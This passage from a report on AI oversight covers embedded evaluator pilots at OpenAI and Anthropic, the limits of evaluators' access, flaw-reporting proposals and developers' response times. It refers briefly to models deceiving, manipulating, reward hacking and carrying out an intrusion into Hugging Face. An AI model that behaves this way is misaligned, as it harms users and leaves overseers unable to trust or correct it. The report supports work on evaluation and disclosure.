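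| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | The public for released models; a board committee for everything |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an arrangement in which six people from Apollo work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

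Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the limits on outsiders' access. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and many records of past training and tests. OpenAI has to approve the staff and any request for more access, and Transluce says this isn't employee-like access. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

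Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If it found a similar problem, its full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public might not hear about it.

These terms are still a real improvement on those of 2025, when evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

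Embedded evaluators could discover and confirm misalignment faster, because they can compare a model's behaviour with its training records and ask the people who built it what happened. An evaluator who could talk to everyone involved might have connected the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Reports from everyone else

Most people who notice a flaw will never have an agreement with the developer. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a better way for them to report flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when testing. Companies would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and give legal protection to researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers whose models could have it too.

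Anyone who can use a model could take part, which might mean millions of people for a popular chatbot. It would mostly help developers confirm flaws faster, because they would get the details they need to reproduce them. It might also help people find flaws sooner, since a researcher who fears losing her account may decide not to look. The developer would still decide what to do about each report.

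Companies have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have reporting channels, but researchers still have to report to each company separately. Researchers are also not fully protected, as Agarwal found when OpenAI revoked his API key during his audit of Kimi K3. His tests of biological knowledge could have looked like attempted misuse, so a company that promises to protect researchers would also need a way to identify them.

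Developers have been quicker to adopt the idea of getting time to respond. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and its agreements with the embedded evaluators provide for disclosure periods. Like any protected period, this makes more sense for security flaws than for most misalignment.

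OpenAI also promised in September 2026 to publish a framework for disclosing its own incidents, after confirming one that involved a German wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The EU code that OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but they don't cover this kind of event. The public could learn more from such a framework about what OpenAI finds, but it wouldn't by itself help an outsider report a flaw.

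### Can a few evaluators replace thousands of strangers?

Anthropic's METR team and OpenAI's Apollo team have six people each. More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's 2025 challenge to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b. A larger group has more varied interests and speaks more languages, and an evaluator at OpenAI would probably never have thought to ask the model about rat poison in Hausa.

Even thousands of outsiders could not have found OpenAI's grading mistake without its training records, and R1's insecure code went unreported for eight months even though anyone could download the weights. Six people with the training data and AI agents to help them search may find some flaws sooner than a crowd without either. It would probably be best to use both the small team and the crowd, since they are likely to miss different flaws.

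Outside tests of a closed model are harder to repeat than tests of an open-weight one. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a university publishes a test of an open-weight model, anyone can run it again, but very few people could repeat METR's work at Anthropic, so it is important that evaluators are independent.

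Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Anthropic announced the terms a month after Gyges wrote this, but they don't remove the objection.

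Part of Anthropic's answer is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in print is also some evidence of independence. But neither ensures that METR can keep its access if Anthropic wants to end it. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep studying them even if the developer dislikes the results.

Evaluators' access can also be too narrow from the start. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before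 discussing anything substantive. An employee worried about a flaw might well keep quiet under that rule.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce and Apollo can both describe the limits of their access publicly, so outsiders will at least be able to see whether OpenAI relaxes them.

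### Who decides once the evaluators find something?

Better access does little good if the developer doesn't act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on a company's decisions.

In the worked example, the closed developer found the flaw after 60 days, and exposure lasted 72 days in all. If embedded evaluators had found it after 30 days, exposure would have fallen to 42 days, a reduction of more than 40%. But in the version where the developer took 180 days to decide, exposure would have fallen only from 247 days to 217, a reduction of about 12%. Evaluators would have been little help with GPT-4o in August 2025 for the same reason.

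Evaluators can still put pressure on a slow developer. A public report makes it harder for a company to say it didn't know about a flaw, and customers can stop using the model without waiting for the company to withdraw it. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee of OpenAI's board. These are good reasons to let evaluators publish quickly, since a company is under much less pressure when only it has seen a finding.

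A developer could go further by agreeing in advance to suspend a model if evaluators confirm a serious flaw, unless the developer can show that the evaluators are wrong. OpenAI already has a similar rule for its own staff when they get the most severe security alerts. Extending it to outside evaluators would shorten the decision stage, but it would let a handful of people interrupt a service that millions use. The company would need to trust the evaluators' judgement, and the public would need to trust that the company hadn't chosen them because they were unlikely to use the power.
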